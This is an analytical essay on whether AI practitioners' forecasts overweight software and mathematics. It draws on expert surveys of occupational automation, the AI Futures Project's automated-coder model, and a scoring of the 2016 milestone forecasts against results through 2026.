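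### Optimists may choose to work on AI

People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this makes experts' forecasts too early on average, even if they learn nothing misleading from working in the field. The effect should be stronger among people who work specifically on AGI.

In a collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers, while everyone else gave later dates than people working in AI. The data are old and the groups are small. The statements made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 other people. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could explain the gap, since AGI researchers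 may know something the others don't.

If selection explained the whole gap, the smaller group's forecasts would be further off. For example, if AGI researchers were 10% of all AI researchers and the average across everyone were correct, a 20-year gap would mean that AGI researchers were 18 years too early and the others only 2 years too late. Forecasts that came mostly from AGI researchers would then be badly skewed.

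Selection for optimism doesn't by itself produce domain proximity bias. A general optimist should predict dates that are too early for both nursing and programming, while still giving each domain a sensible weight. Selection would affect the weights only if the field attracted people who regard programming and mathematics as the core of intelligence. That is plausible, but comparing AGI researchers with others doesn't test it.

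### Other people's work looks simpler

Specialists may also be too pessimistic about their own field and too optimistic about others, because they know the obstacles in their own work but see only the results of other people's. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found a related effect, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do.

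*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

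An engineer might similarly think of a lawyer's job as reading and writing documents, until asked to explain how a lawyer decides which clause to give up in a negotiation. AI may make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to outside sources can make people think they know what they could only look up. An engineer who has just generated a convincing contract may feel there isn't much more to contract law.

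Extending the idea from zips to professions is a guess, and the survey evidence often used to support it is weak. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans believe the threat of job automation is real* (2016) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 65% of American adults expected machines to do much of the work humans do within 50 years, while 80% expected their own occupation to survive. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* more recently surveyed over 1,500 American workers and found that 24% saw AI as a direct threat to their own career and 42% as a threat to jobs more broadly.

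The answers in each pair are consistent with each other. An occupation can survive after machines take over much of its work. And if AI threatened a quarter of all careers, everyone could rightly see a broad threat while only a quarter of people saw a threat to their own career. People may also prefer not to believe that their own job is at risk.

Availability should make programmers too impressed by AI's successes in code, whereas this mechanism should make them too cautious, because they know the obstacles well. The expert panel was too cautious when it forecast far too low a score on very hard programming problems. In other fields, the illusion of explanatory depth would make practitioners too optimistic by distorting their estimates of capability, not the weights.

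### Code as a tool for other work

AI practitioners have some sound reasons to watch software closely. AI can do much office work by writing and running code, so progress in coding also increases what it can do in accounting or logistics.

Programmers may overestimate how many problems are suited to software. According to a passage that Willison (2026) shared on his programming blog, programmers learn to see everything as a "software-shaped problem". They rename a week's holiday photographs with one command, while other people click on each file in turn. Non-programmers do miss many uses for code because nobody taught them to look, but most people's problems still aren't suited to software.

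AI companies also concentrate on code because they see it as the fastest route to AGI as well as a source of revenue, according to Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*. If AI can do the programming needed for AI research, the research may speed up and produce systems that are better at everything else. Software would then deserve close attention even from people who care only about another field, such as nursing.

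### From an automated coder to general capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has turned this argument into a detailed model. The model's first milestone is the "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

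The model then runs through three stages. AI first takes over coding, which lets researchers build and run experiments faster. It next acquires "research taste", the judgment needed to choose which experiments are worth running. Finally, better AI produces better research methods, which produce better AI. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. The process leads to AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and later to superintelligence.

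In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group has since moved its dates slightly earlier. A third forecaster in the group gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government slowdown wouldn't count against them.

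The original model relied on METR's time horizons for coding tasks, and its results depended heavily on whether the trend was speeding up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, compared with ten at a constant pace.

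The forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming at an AI company. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is U₀ today, the doubling time is d, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U\*, the remaining time is

t = d · log₂((U\* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo puts today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, which gives about 21 months until an automated coder. Starting instead from an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in a study of developers, gives about 33 months. Keeping the starting uplift at 2 but using a doubling time of ten months gives about 42 months.

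The doubling time is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo thinks the employees probably exaggerate, and he chose a slower rate than their estimates imply. METR's lower figure is also flawed, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. So even a sophisticated model of general capability depends partly on programmers' impressions of how much AI helps with programming.

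### Does faster AI research reach other fields?

*Utility Barriers for AI Assistance in Knowledge Work* calls exponential self-improvement "laughable" because AI development now depends on power stations, data centres and chip factories, making it more like heavy industry than software. This is a good objection to the view that code is the only input, but a weaker one to the AI Futures model, which treats computing power as a separate input and lets better software get more out of it. Lifland worries that a shortage of training data could also slow progress, especially where AI companies can't rely on synthetic data. Fields where work is hard to check seem the most likely to have this problem.

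Faster AI research also can't shorten every delay. Suppose that, at today's pace, automating a field would take 15 years of AI research followed by 5 years of physical trials. If research becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 6.5. If the field instead needs 5 years of research and 15 of trials, the total falls only to 15.5 years. The same breakthrough in coding should therefore move forecasts for office work much more than forecasts for surgery.

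*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* makes a more basic objection, that the argument from automated research is circular. Current AI research consists largely of trying out engineering improvements quickly. Coding assistants will bring AGI closer if this kind of research leads to AGI, but someone who doubts that it does has no reason to change their mind because the research gets faster. The post also suggests that if AI already speeds up research, the trend that forecasters extrapolate may include that effect, so adding a further acceleration could count it twice.

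Defenders reply that the starting assumption has independent support, because in about five years this sort of research produced machines that can converse, write programs and give advice. They also argue that earlier systems were too weak to speed up research noticeably, so past trends show little of that effect. A note added to the post in 2026 reads "It looks like I was wrong!"

The argument is more conditional than circular. Faster research brings a goal closer only if the research was already heading toward it, and showing that it was takes evidence from outside software. Rapid progress in code can show that an automated coder is near, but to show that nursing or law will follow, a forecaster needs cases where general improvements to AI brought gains in fields the developers hadn't specifically trained it for.

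## What do surveys show about how practitioners judge different kinds of work?

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within about two decades. The estimate depended on how a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers judged other people's jobs. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, describes the procedure. The group met at a workshop in Oxford and labelled 70 occupations from O\*NET by hand as at risk or not, choosing only those they felt confident about. They labelled 37 as at risk. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to 702 occupations.

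The classifier reproduced the labels well. The accuracy rates that Walsh quotes imply that it missed 7 of the 37 occupations marked at risk and wrongly marked 2 of the other 33 as at risk. This shows that it had learned the group's opinions, but doesn't show whether those opinions were right.

Frey and Osborne expected complex perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence to limit automation. Physical and social work, which benchmarks now mostly leave out, was therefore central to their account of what would be hard to automate.

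### Experts were more cautious than outsiders

In early 2017 Walsh gave the same 70 occupations to much larger groups. The AI experts had published at two leading AI conferences, and the robotics experts were conference authors and fellows of a professional society. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news and comment website. Walsh also asked when computers could do most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier target than HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it.

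| Group | People | Mean number at risk, out of 70 | Median date for an even chance of matching people in most professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 2039 |

Both expert groups marked significantly fewer occupations than the non-experts and gave dates more than twenty years later. This is the opposite of what we would expect if working in AI simply made people too hopeful about automation. But AI wrote very little software in 2017, so experts who generalized from their own field had less reason for optimism than they would today.

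The gap between the two expert groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Judging by the spread of answers, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to four or five occupations, so the survey doesn't rule out a modest effect of specialty.

Walsh reports how many occupations people marked as at risk but not which ones, and the choice of occupations matters more than the total for domain proximity bias. A roboticist might leave unmarked the jobs that need skilled hands, and a language researcher the jobs that need good writing, yet both could mark 30 occupations. The survey's layout may also have made the totals more similar. Each page combined five occupations from the high-risk end of Frey and Osborne's ranking with five from the low-risk end, which might have encouraged everyone to mark about half.

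Most of the non-experts had degrees, so they were not typical members of the public either. They reached the survey through an article about a computer beating top poker players, which also discussed Frey and Osborne's study. The article may have left them more impressed by automation than usual. Their median of 37 occupations matches the number that the Oxford workshop had chosen.

Survey results also depend on which practitioners are asked. Walsh points out that an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom drew 72 of its 170 respondents from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). This group was the most eager to reply and typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Müller and Bostrom's overall median for a similar question was 2040, almost the same as the median for Walsh's non-experts.

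### Truck drivers, salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers

AI Impacts and its academic partners have surveyed AI researchers three times with nearly the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents who had published at two machine-learning conferences, a response rate of 21%. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues, a response rate of 15%.

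In each survey, some respondents estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. The questionnaire published by AI Impacts (2022) next asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and then asked about full automation of labor (FAOL).

Half the respondents gave the number of years until a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated number of years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers:

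| Full automation of | Years until an even chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| An occupation among the last | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |

When Grace and colleagues pooled respondents' probability curves, they found an even chance that AI could do the work of truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. The pooled forecasts for the job of AI researcher were much later, 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied as undergraduates. For this job, pooling gives later dates than the median because some respondents gave extremely distant ones.

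Some of the answers are inconsistent. The median forecast was 100 years for an occupation "among the last" to become automatable, but 90 years for all occupations. If everyone had answered both questions consistently, the median for all occupations would have been at least as long as the median for that one. People seem to have answered each question separately, without working out a general date from the jobs they had just considered.

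Respondents to the 2022 survey gave truck drivers a 90% chance of becoming automatable within 50 years, retail salespeople 80% and surgeons about 50%, according to HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023). These are probabilities of automating the whole job, though HolonIQ takes the surgeon figure to mean that half of surgeons' work may be automated.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues rank the occupations among other milestones. Truck driving falls between two tasks that respondents expected AI to do in about 12 years, or around 2035, and retail sales comes slightly earlier. Surgery comes later than solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which respondents expected AI to do in 27 years, and AI research comes later still.

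Respondents expected AI to be able to drive trucks in about 11 years when surveyed in 2016, and in about 12 years when surveyed in 2023. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 60% chance of being able to do retail sales within 20 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports a median of 50% for the same interval in 2023. The dates forecast for surgeons' work were also later than in 2016. Of the four jobs, only the respondents' own was forecast to be closer than before.

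### A year of chatbots changed some dates and not others

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the change in forecasts is a rough test of how researchers extrapolate from progress in language and code to other kinds of work. Grace and colleagues compared the two years using respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, and left out the most extreme answers. A positive number means the expected date moved closer.

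| Forecast of an even chance | Average change, in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

Forecasts of distant dates can shift by more years, which explains part of this pattern but probably not all of it. The pooled wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by more than a third, from 38 years to 24. If the wait for automated truck driving had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have fallen by about four years, which is outside the interval. Researchers evidently didn't assume that progress in chatbots meant progress in automated driving.

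The change in HLMI is harder to interpret. HLMI includes driving and surgery, yet its forecast date moved by about twice as many years as the date for surgery. This could be because researchers gave too much weight to news from language and code. It could also be reasonable if they believed that cognitive work like their own would be the last obstacle, because a 22-year change in the date for AI research should then bring HLMI much closer.

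Respondents put HLMI before the automation of AI researchers, which counts against the second explanation. In 2016 the median wait was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for AI researchers, and the order was the same in 2023. A machine that does every task better than people must be able to do AI research, so HLMI should not come first. Different people answered the two questions, but each group was a random part of the same sample, so this shouldn't matter much.

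### Why put one's own job last?

In 2023, respondents also put programmers and mathematicians high among the last workers to be replaced. Grace and colleagues sorted the written answers into O\*NET job families, and "computer and mathematical" work had the most mentions (91), followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). If all 774 people who gave a date for FAOL also named a job, the 91 mentions are at most about 12% of the answers, so this was far from a general view. Still, many AI researchers didn't regard their own field as easy to automate.

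In 2023, respondents expected it to take 19 years before AI could carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper, and they expected full automation of the research job to take longer. They may have been right, because the job includes deciding which questions are worth asking, and this might remain hard for AI long after it can write the code for an experiment.

Other people's jobs may also have looked simpler to AI researchers than they are, as the illusion of explanatory depth would predict. A researcher asked about "retail salesperson" might think of scanning goods and taking payment, and forget about helping customers who don't know what they want. But the survey can't show that this happened, because no salespeople answered the same questions.

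A third possibility is that respondents are reluctant to imagine being replaced. They skipped the question about automating AI researchers more often than any other, but 90% still answered it, compared with 96% for a typical question, so this is at best weak evidence of discomfort.

All three explanations concern how capable AI will become in a domain, not how much weight the domain gets in a general forecast. But if researchers give their own field too much weight and also expect AI to struggle there, their general forecasts will be too late. The bias may have been more likely to run in this direction in 2016. By 2023, researchers had become much more optimistic about automating their own job, so the same weights would have produced earlier general forecasts.

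Even within the profession, forecasts differed by where researchers had studied. In 2016, those who had studied in North America expected retail sales to be automated in about 20 years, and those who had studied in Asia expected it in 10. For truck driving, the two groups were less than half a year apart. Grace and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps "retail sales" meant different work to different people because they pictured different kinds of shop.

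### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The dates for HLMI and FAOL have been far apart in all three surveys:

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Respondents gave much later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Domain proximity bias is one possible explanation. The FAOL respondents had just considered a truck driver, a surgeon and a salesperson, and if the bias exists, considering other jobs first should lead to later dates.

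However, the FAOL and HLMI questions differed in several ways. The FAOL question was about occupations instead of tasks, and only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL respondents had also considered AI researchers and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Their later dates might come from thinking about one very hard job, possibly their own, rather than from being reminded of work outside their field, such as jobs in shops and hospitals. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking everyone the same HLMI question but having half of them consider the occupations first.

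The answers also depend surprisingly little on how the target is defined. Walsh's AI experts gave a median date of 2061 for machines that match a typical person in most professions. When AI Impacts asked in a comparable way in its 2016 survey, the median was 2057 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second target is much harder and should come later. The samples differed, but many respondents may have been estimating a date for a vague idea of human-level AI. It seems likely that they weren't going through a list of jobs to find the last one.

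A further result from 2023 hints at where that idea comes from. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years, and the pace stays constant, the remaining time is

t(1 − f) / f

At a constant pace, someone who has seen 20% of the distance covered in five years would have 20 years left. In the surveys' published description, the years elapsed are instead divided by the fraction covered, which gives the total time from when the person started. Both versions are crude extrapolations, but the median projection was 19 years, which is close to the pooled forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

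Researchers' general forecasts therefore resembled what they saw in their own areas. They may have projected their own experience onto everything else, or AI may have been advancing at a similar pace in many areas of research. The areas were AI subfields such as speech recognition and reinforcement learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about work outside AI, such as nursing and law. A stronger test would be whether people in fast-moving areas give earlier dates for HLMI than people in slow ones.

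Adamczewski found that the HLMI results have been reported far more widely than the FAOL results. Readers who know only the 2047 date have therefore seen the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Adamczewski proposes combining the two, so that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Respondents also disagreed widely. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities between 1% and 60%. Opinion about FAOL is especially divided. For 2080 and 2100, many researchers gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%. The form of the question also matters. In 2023, respondents asked for dates put HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. A difference of a few years between the forecasts for two professions would mean little compared with that 17-year gap.

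### Newer surveys

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, still uses answers from 2023. Its forecasts for occupations were therefore made before most of the progress in AI agents, and current researchers might give very different dates. Newer surveys tend to cover different people or questions. In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, 90% of forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, but Epoch AI describes them as roughly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so they aren't a later sample of the population surveyed in 2023.

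The WORKBank study, which Stanford University researchers published in 2025, comes closer to measuring judgments about separate kinds of work. Its 52 AI experts rated how well AI could do tasks from 104 occupations. Asking about particular tasks makes it harder for an expert to rely on a vague picture of a job. But the experts were still judging other people's work, and there were only half as many experts as occupations. The researchers asked workers which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over, not whether AI could do them, so the study can't show whether an accountant and an AI developer would disagree about AI's ability to do accounting.

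### AI company staff compared with other groups

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared AI practitioners with outsiders. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents divided their probability among three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

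- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

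Karger and colleagues told respondents to count a capability only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do, and to ignore delays in adoption. For most of the analysis, they combined the company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts". The table shows the range of probabilities given by the middle half of each group.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
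| AI experts | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| General public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

The AI experts and the economists gave almost the same answers. Superforecasters were somewhat more sceptical, giving slow progress an average probability of 45.0%, compared with 38.6% for economists. That 6.4-point gap is much smaller than the 43 points between the lower and upper quartiles of the AI experts' answers. All the groups considered the rapid scenario the least likely, though the public gave it a slightly higher probability than the economists or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows a similar pattern, although its experts tend to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree.

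The groups differed more about the economy. If the rapid scenario came true, the median AI expert expected annual US growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, while the median economist expected 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small relative to disagreement within them, and that disagreement about the long-run economy was mostly about the effects of capable AI, not how fast AI would improve.

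These results are evidence against a large bias specific to practitioners, because economists have no obvious reason to overweight software. They are weaker evidence against a bias that everyone shares. Economists and superforecasters read about the same benchmarks and coding agents as AI developers do, and may give software the same weight as a result. The survey could also miss a moderate difference between people who build AI and everyone else, since it included only 27 company employees and grouped them with policy researchers.

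Answers to the scenario question also don't show how much weight each capability received. The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics, and AI could easily be at the rapid level in one of these and the slow level in another. Respondents had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match overall.

Suppose two people both expect rapid progress in research and problem-solving, moderate progress in creativity and independent action, and slow progress in robotics. If slow scores 1, moderate 2 and rapid 3, a person who weights all five areas equally gets an average of 2.2, which is closest to moderate. A person who gives research and problem-solving 40% each, and splits the rest equally, gets about 2.7 and chooses rapid. Some of the disagreement within each group could come from different weights rather than different forecasts,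 but a single choice among three scenarios can't show how much.

### Nobody has asked about the weights

None of these surveys asked respondents how much weight they gave each domain in their general forecast, and no other published survey appears to have done so. Surveys therefore neither directly support nor refute the claim that practitioners overweight software and mathematics.

In the 2023 survey, the 774 people who gave a date for FAOL also answered questions about truck drivers, salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers. An analyst could check which of the four job forecasts best predicts a person's date for FAOL. If respondents' dates for AI researchers predicted their FAOL dates much better than their dates for surgeons did, that would suggest that their general forecasts followed their own field.

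The result would still need careful interpretation, because optimists give early dates for everything, so respondents' dates for all four jobs would probably predict their dates for FAOL to some extent. FAOL also depends on the last job to become automatable, so a respondent who believes that AI research will be among the last is right to give it most of the weight. The analyst would need to look at respondents who expect surgery to take longer than AI research. If their FAOL dates still followed their dates for AI research more closely than their dates for surgery, that would be hard to explain without some form of domain proximity bias.

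## How accurate were forecasts of specific milestones and test scores?

The 2016 survey also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, including folding laundry, writing simple programs and proving theorems. Grace and colleagues showed each milestone to a random subset of at least 24 respondents. Because one population made forecasts in many domains at the same time and in the same format, its errors can be compared across domains. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to, so the answers are forecasts of capability, not adoption.

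### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's forecasts for 32 milestones six and a half years later. Respondents had estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore took the median answers and counted the milestones that should have been feasible 5.5 years after the survey, which left a year for a laboratory to do the work. On this measure, the experts expected about nine milestones to have happened, and ten had.

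To calculate a Brier score, Levermore counted each forecast as the highest of its three probabilities whose date had passed, or as 10% if no date had passed. Respondents gave simple Python programming a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so it counted as a 10% forecast. AI reached that milestone, so the experts scored 0.81 on it. The average score over all the milestones is 0.21 in one version of the post and 0.19 in another. The medians in Levermore's table, rounded in this way, give 0.21. Multiplying all the forecast times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, so the experts had the overall pace about right.

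Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. The evidence may be even weaker than that, because this was a single shuffle and it scored worse than the 0.27 average over every possible shuffle of the rounded forecasts. About one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.216. The researchers knew roughly how much AI would achieve by 2023, but their forecasts of which milestones it would reach were barely better than a constant guess.

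Changing a single verdict can also shift the score. Levermore decided in February 2023 that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2023 as the year it could. The experts had given the essay milestone a 10% chance, so counting it as achieved raises the Brier score to 0.24.

Levermore's impression was that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Sorting the 32 milestones by kind and adding up the rounded probabilities gives a similar result, though rounding lowers the expected total from 9 to 6.8.

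| Kind of milestone | Number | Expected by early 2023 | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, answering questions and code | 12 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Images, video, speech and music | 7 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Playing games | 7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Robots | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Finding the physical laws of a virtual world | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In 2023 the only evidence that robotics had fallen behind the forecasts was the laundry milestone, because respondents had given the other two robot milestones only a small chance of being met by then. The shortfall in games is larger and harder to reconcile with the idea that practitioners understand their own field. The survey began less than two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, when games were one of the field's main test beds and every result was scored. Respondents expected AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds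 within four years, and it hadn't done so by 2023. Lack of interest may explain some of the shortfall, since Levermore counted only public results and a company that could win at Angry Birds has little to gain from proving it.

### The same questions six years later

Researchers answered the same 32 questions again in summer 2022. Alexander graded both rounds and found that the earlier one was more accurate. In the 2016 round, six milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. In the 2022 round, nine arrived early and none late, and respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving by then.

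Some of the wrong forecasts in the 2022 survey were for things AI had already done. The poker program Pluribus beat professional players in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The median forecast for writing simple Python code was 2025, though Alexander dates that milestone to 2021. Respondents may have doubted that they were reading these questions correctly, because AI had already met the milestones. That would not explain the forecasts for five other milestones, which Alexander's judges said were met by ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

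Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, whatever the year of the survey. If they always give about six years for a problem that seems "hard but not impossible", the same answer could look very accurate in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. In the 2022 survey, the median milestone's forecast date was three years later than in the 2016 survey. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same date, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years away. If Alexander is right, the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts might be partly luck.

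The two largest shifts toward earlier dates were in mathematics. The forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for North American undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027, and the forecast for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. The new date for the Putnam turned out to be close.

### The milestones in December 2026

The median dates for most of the 2016 forecasts have now passed. Checking the forecasts requires the full wording of the questions, because the short labels can mislead. For example, "Write good Python code" referred only to writing concise, readable code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, from a specification and some examples.

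The laundry milestone required a robot to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that robots from two leading companies took about five times as long as a person to fold towels. One company reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took at least ten times as long as a person. A third company, DYNA Robotics, had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients, and its robot folded napkins at about 60% of human speed. In December 2026, Popular Science still considered a robot folding a single towel newsworthy (DeGeurin, *Robots are finally folding towels*, 2026). AI has therefore missed this milestone by at least five years.

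The LEGO milestone required a robot with ordinary hardware to build any set from its pieces and printed instructions, and the systems described here are not close to that. *JARVIS* (2026) tested nine AI models on 50 such tasks in simulation, with each model following a picture manual and controlling a robot arm. Each task covered part of a longer build and required adding 1 to 29 bricks. The models averaged 14.71 points out of 100 even with ready-made skills for handling bricks, and 7.88 with generic tools. Scores fell sharply as the number of bricks rose. In *WorkBenchMark*, Ma, Swoboda and colleagues (2026) had a planning system build simple structures from the larger Duplo bricks with a real robot arm. It succeeded in nine of ten trials at stacking and seven of ten at shapes such as a bridge, and they left complex shapes for later. The robotics company Generalist, in *The Robots Build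 Now, Too*, describes a robot that copies a small LEGO structure a person has just built.

The running milestone went much better. It required a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by Honor, a Chinese smartphone company, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). It averaged just under 12 minutes for each 5 km, faster than any person has run that distance. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) adds that the robot ran without remote control. The race wasn't 5 km and the robot didn't run against people, but these differences are too minor to call the milestone unmet.

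The forecast had looked hopeless a year earlier. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* reports a winning time of 2 minutes 21.64 seconds over 1,500 metres in August 2026, down from 6 minutes 34.40 seconds at the previous games. The human record is 3 minutes 26 seconds. Progress in physical tasks isn't always slow, and a forecaster who had pushed back every robotics date because of the laundry forecast would have got this one wrong.

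In mathematics, AI reached a milestone decades earlier than forecast. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's theorem-proving system solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The system finished eight by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days. The count of eight is slightly generous, because Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 185 minutes for one morning problem, and contestants have three hours for all six. A strict judge could require a perfect paper within the time limit, but the forecasting question set no time limit, and a delay of a few months would hardly matter to a forecast that was off by 25 years.

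The theorem milestone required a system that routinely and autonomously proves results worthy of today's top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". Major proofs followed in 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community that maintains Lean confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

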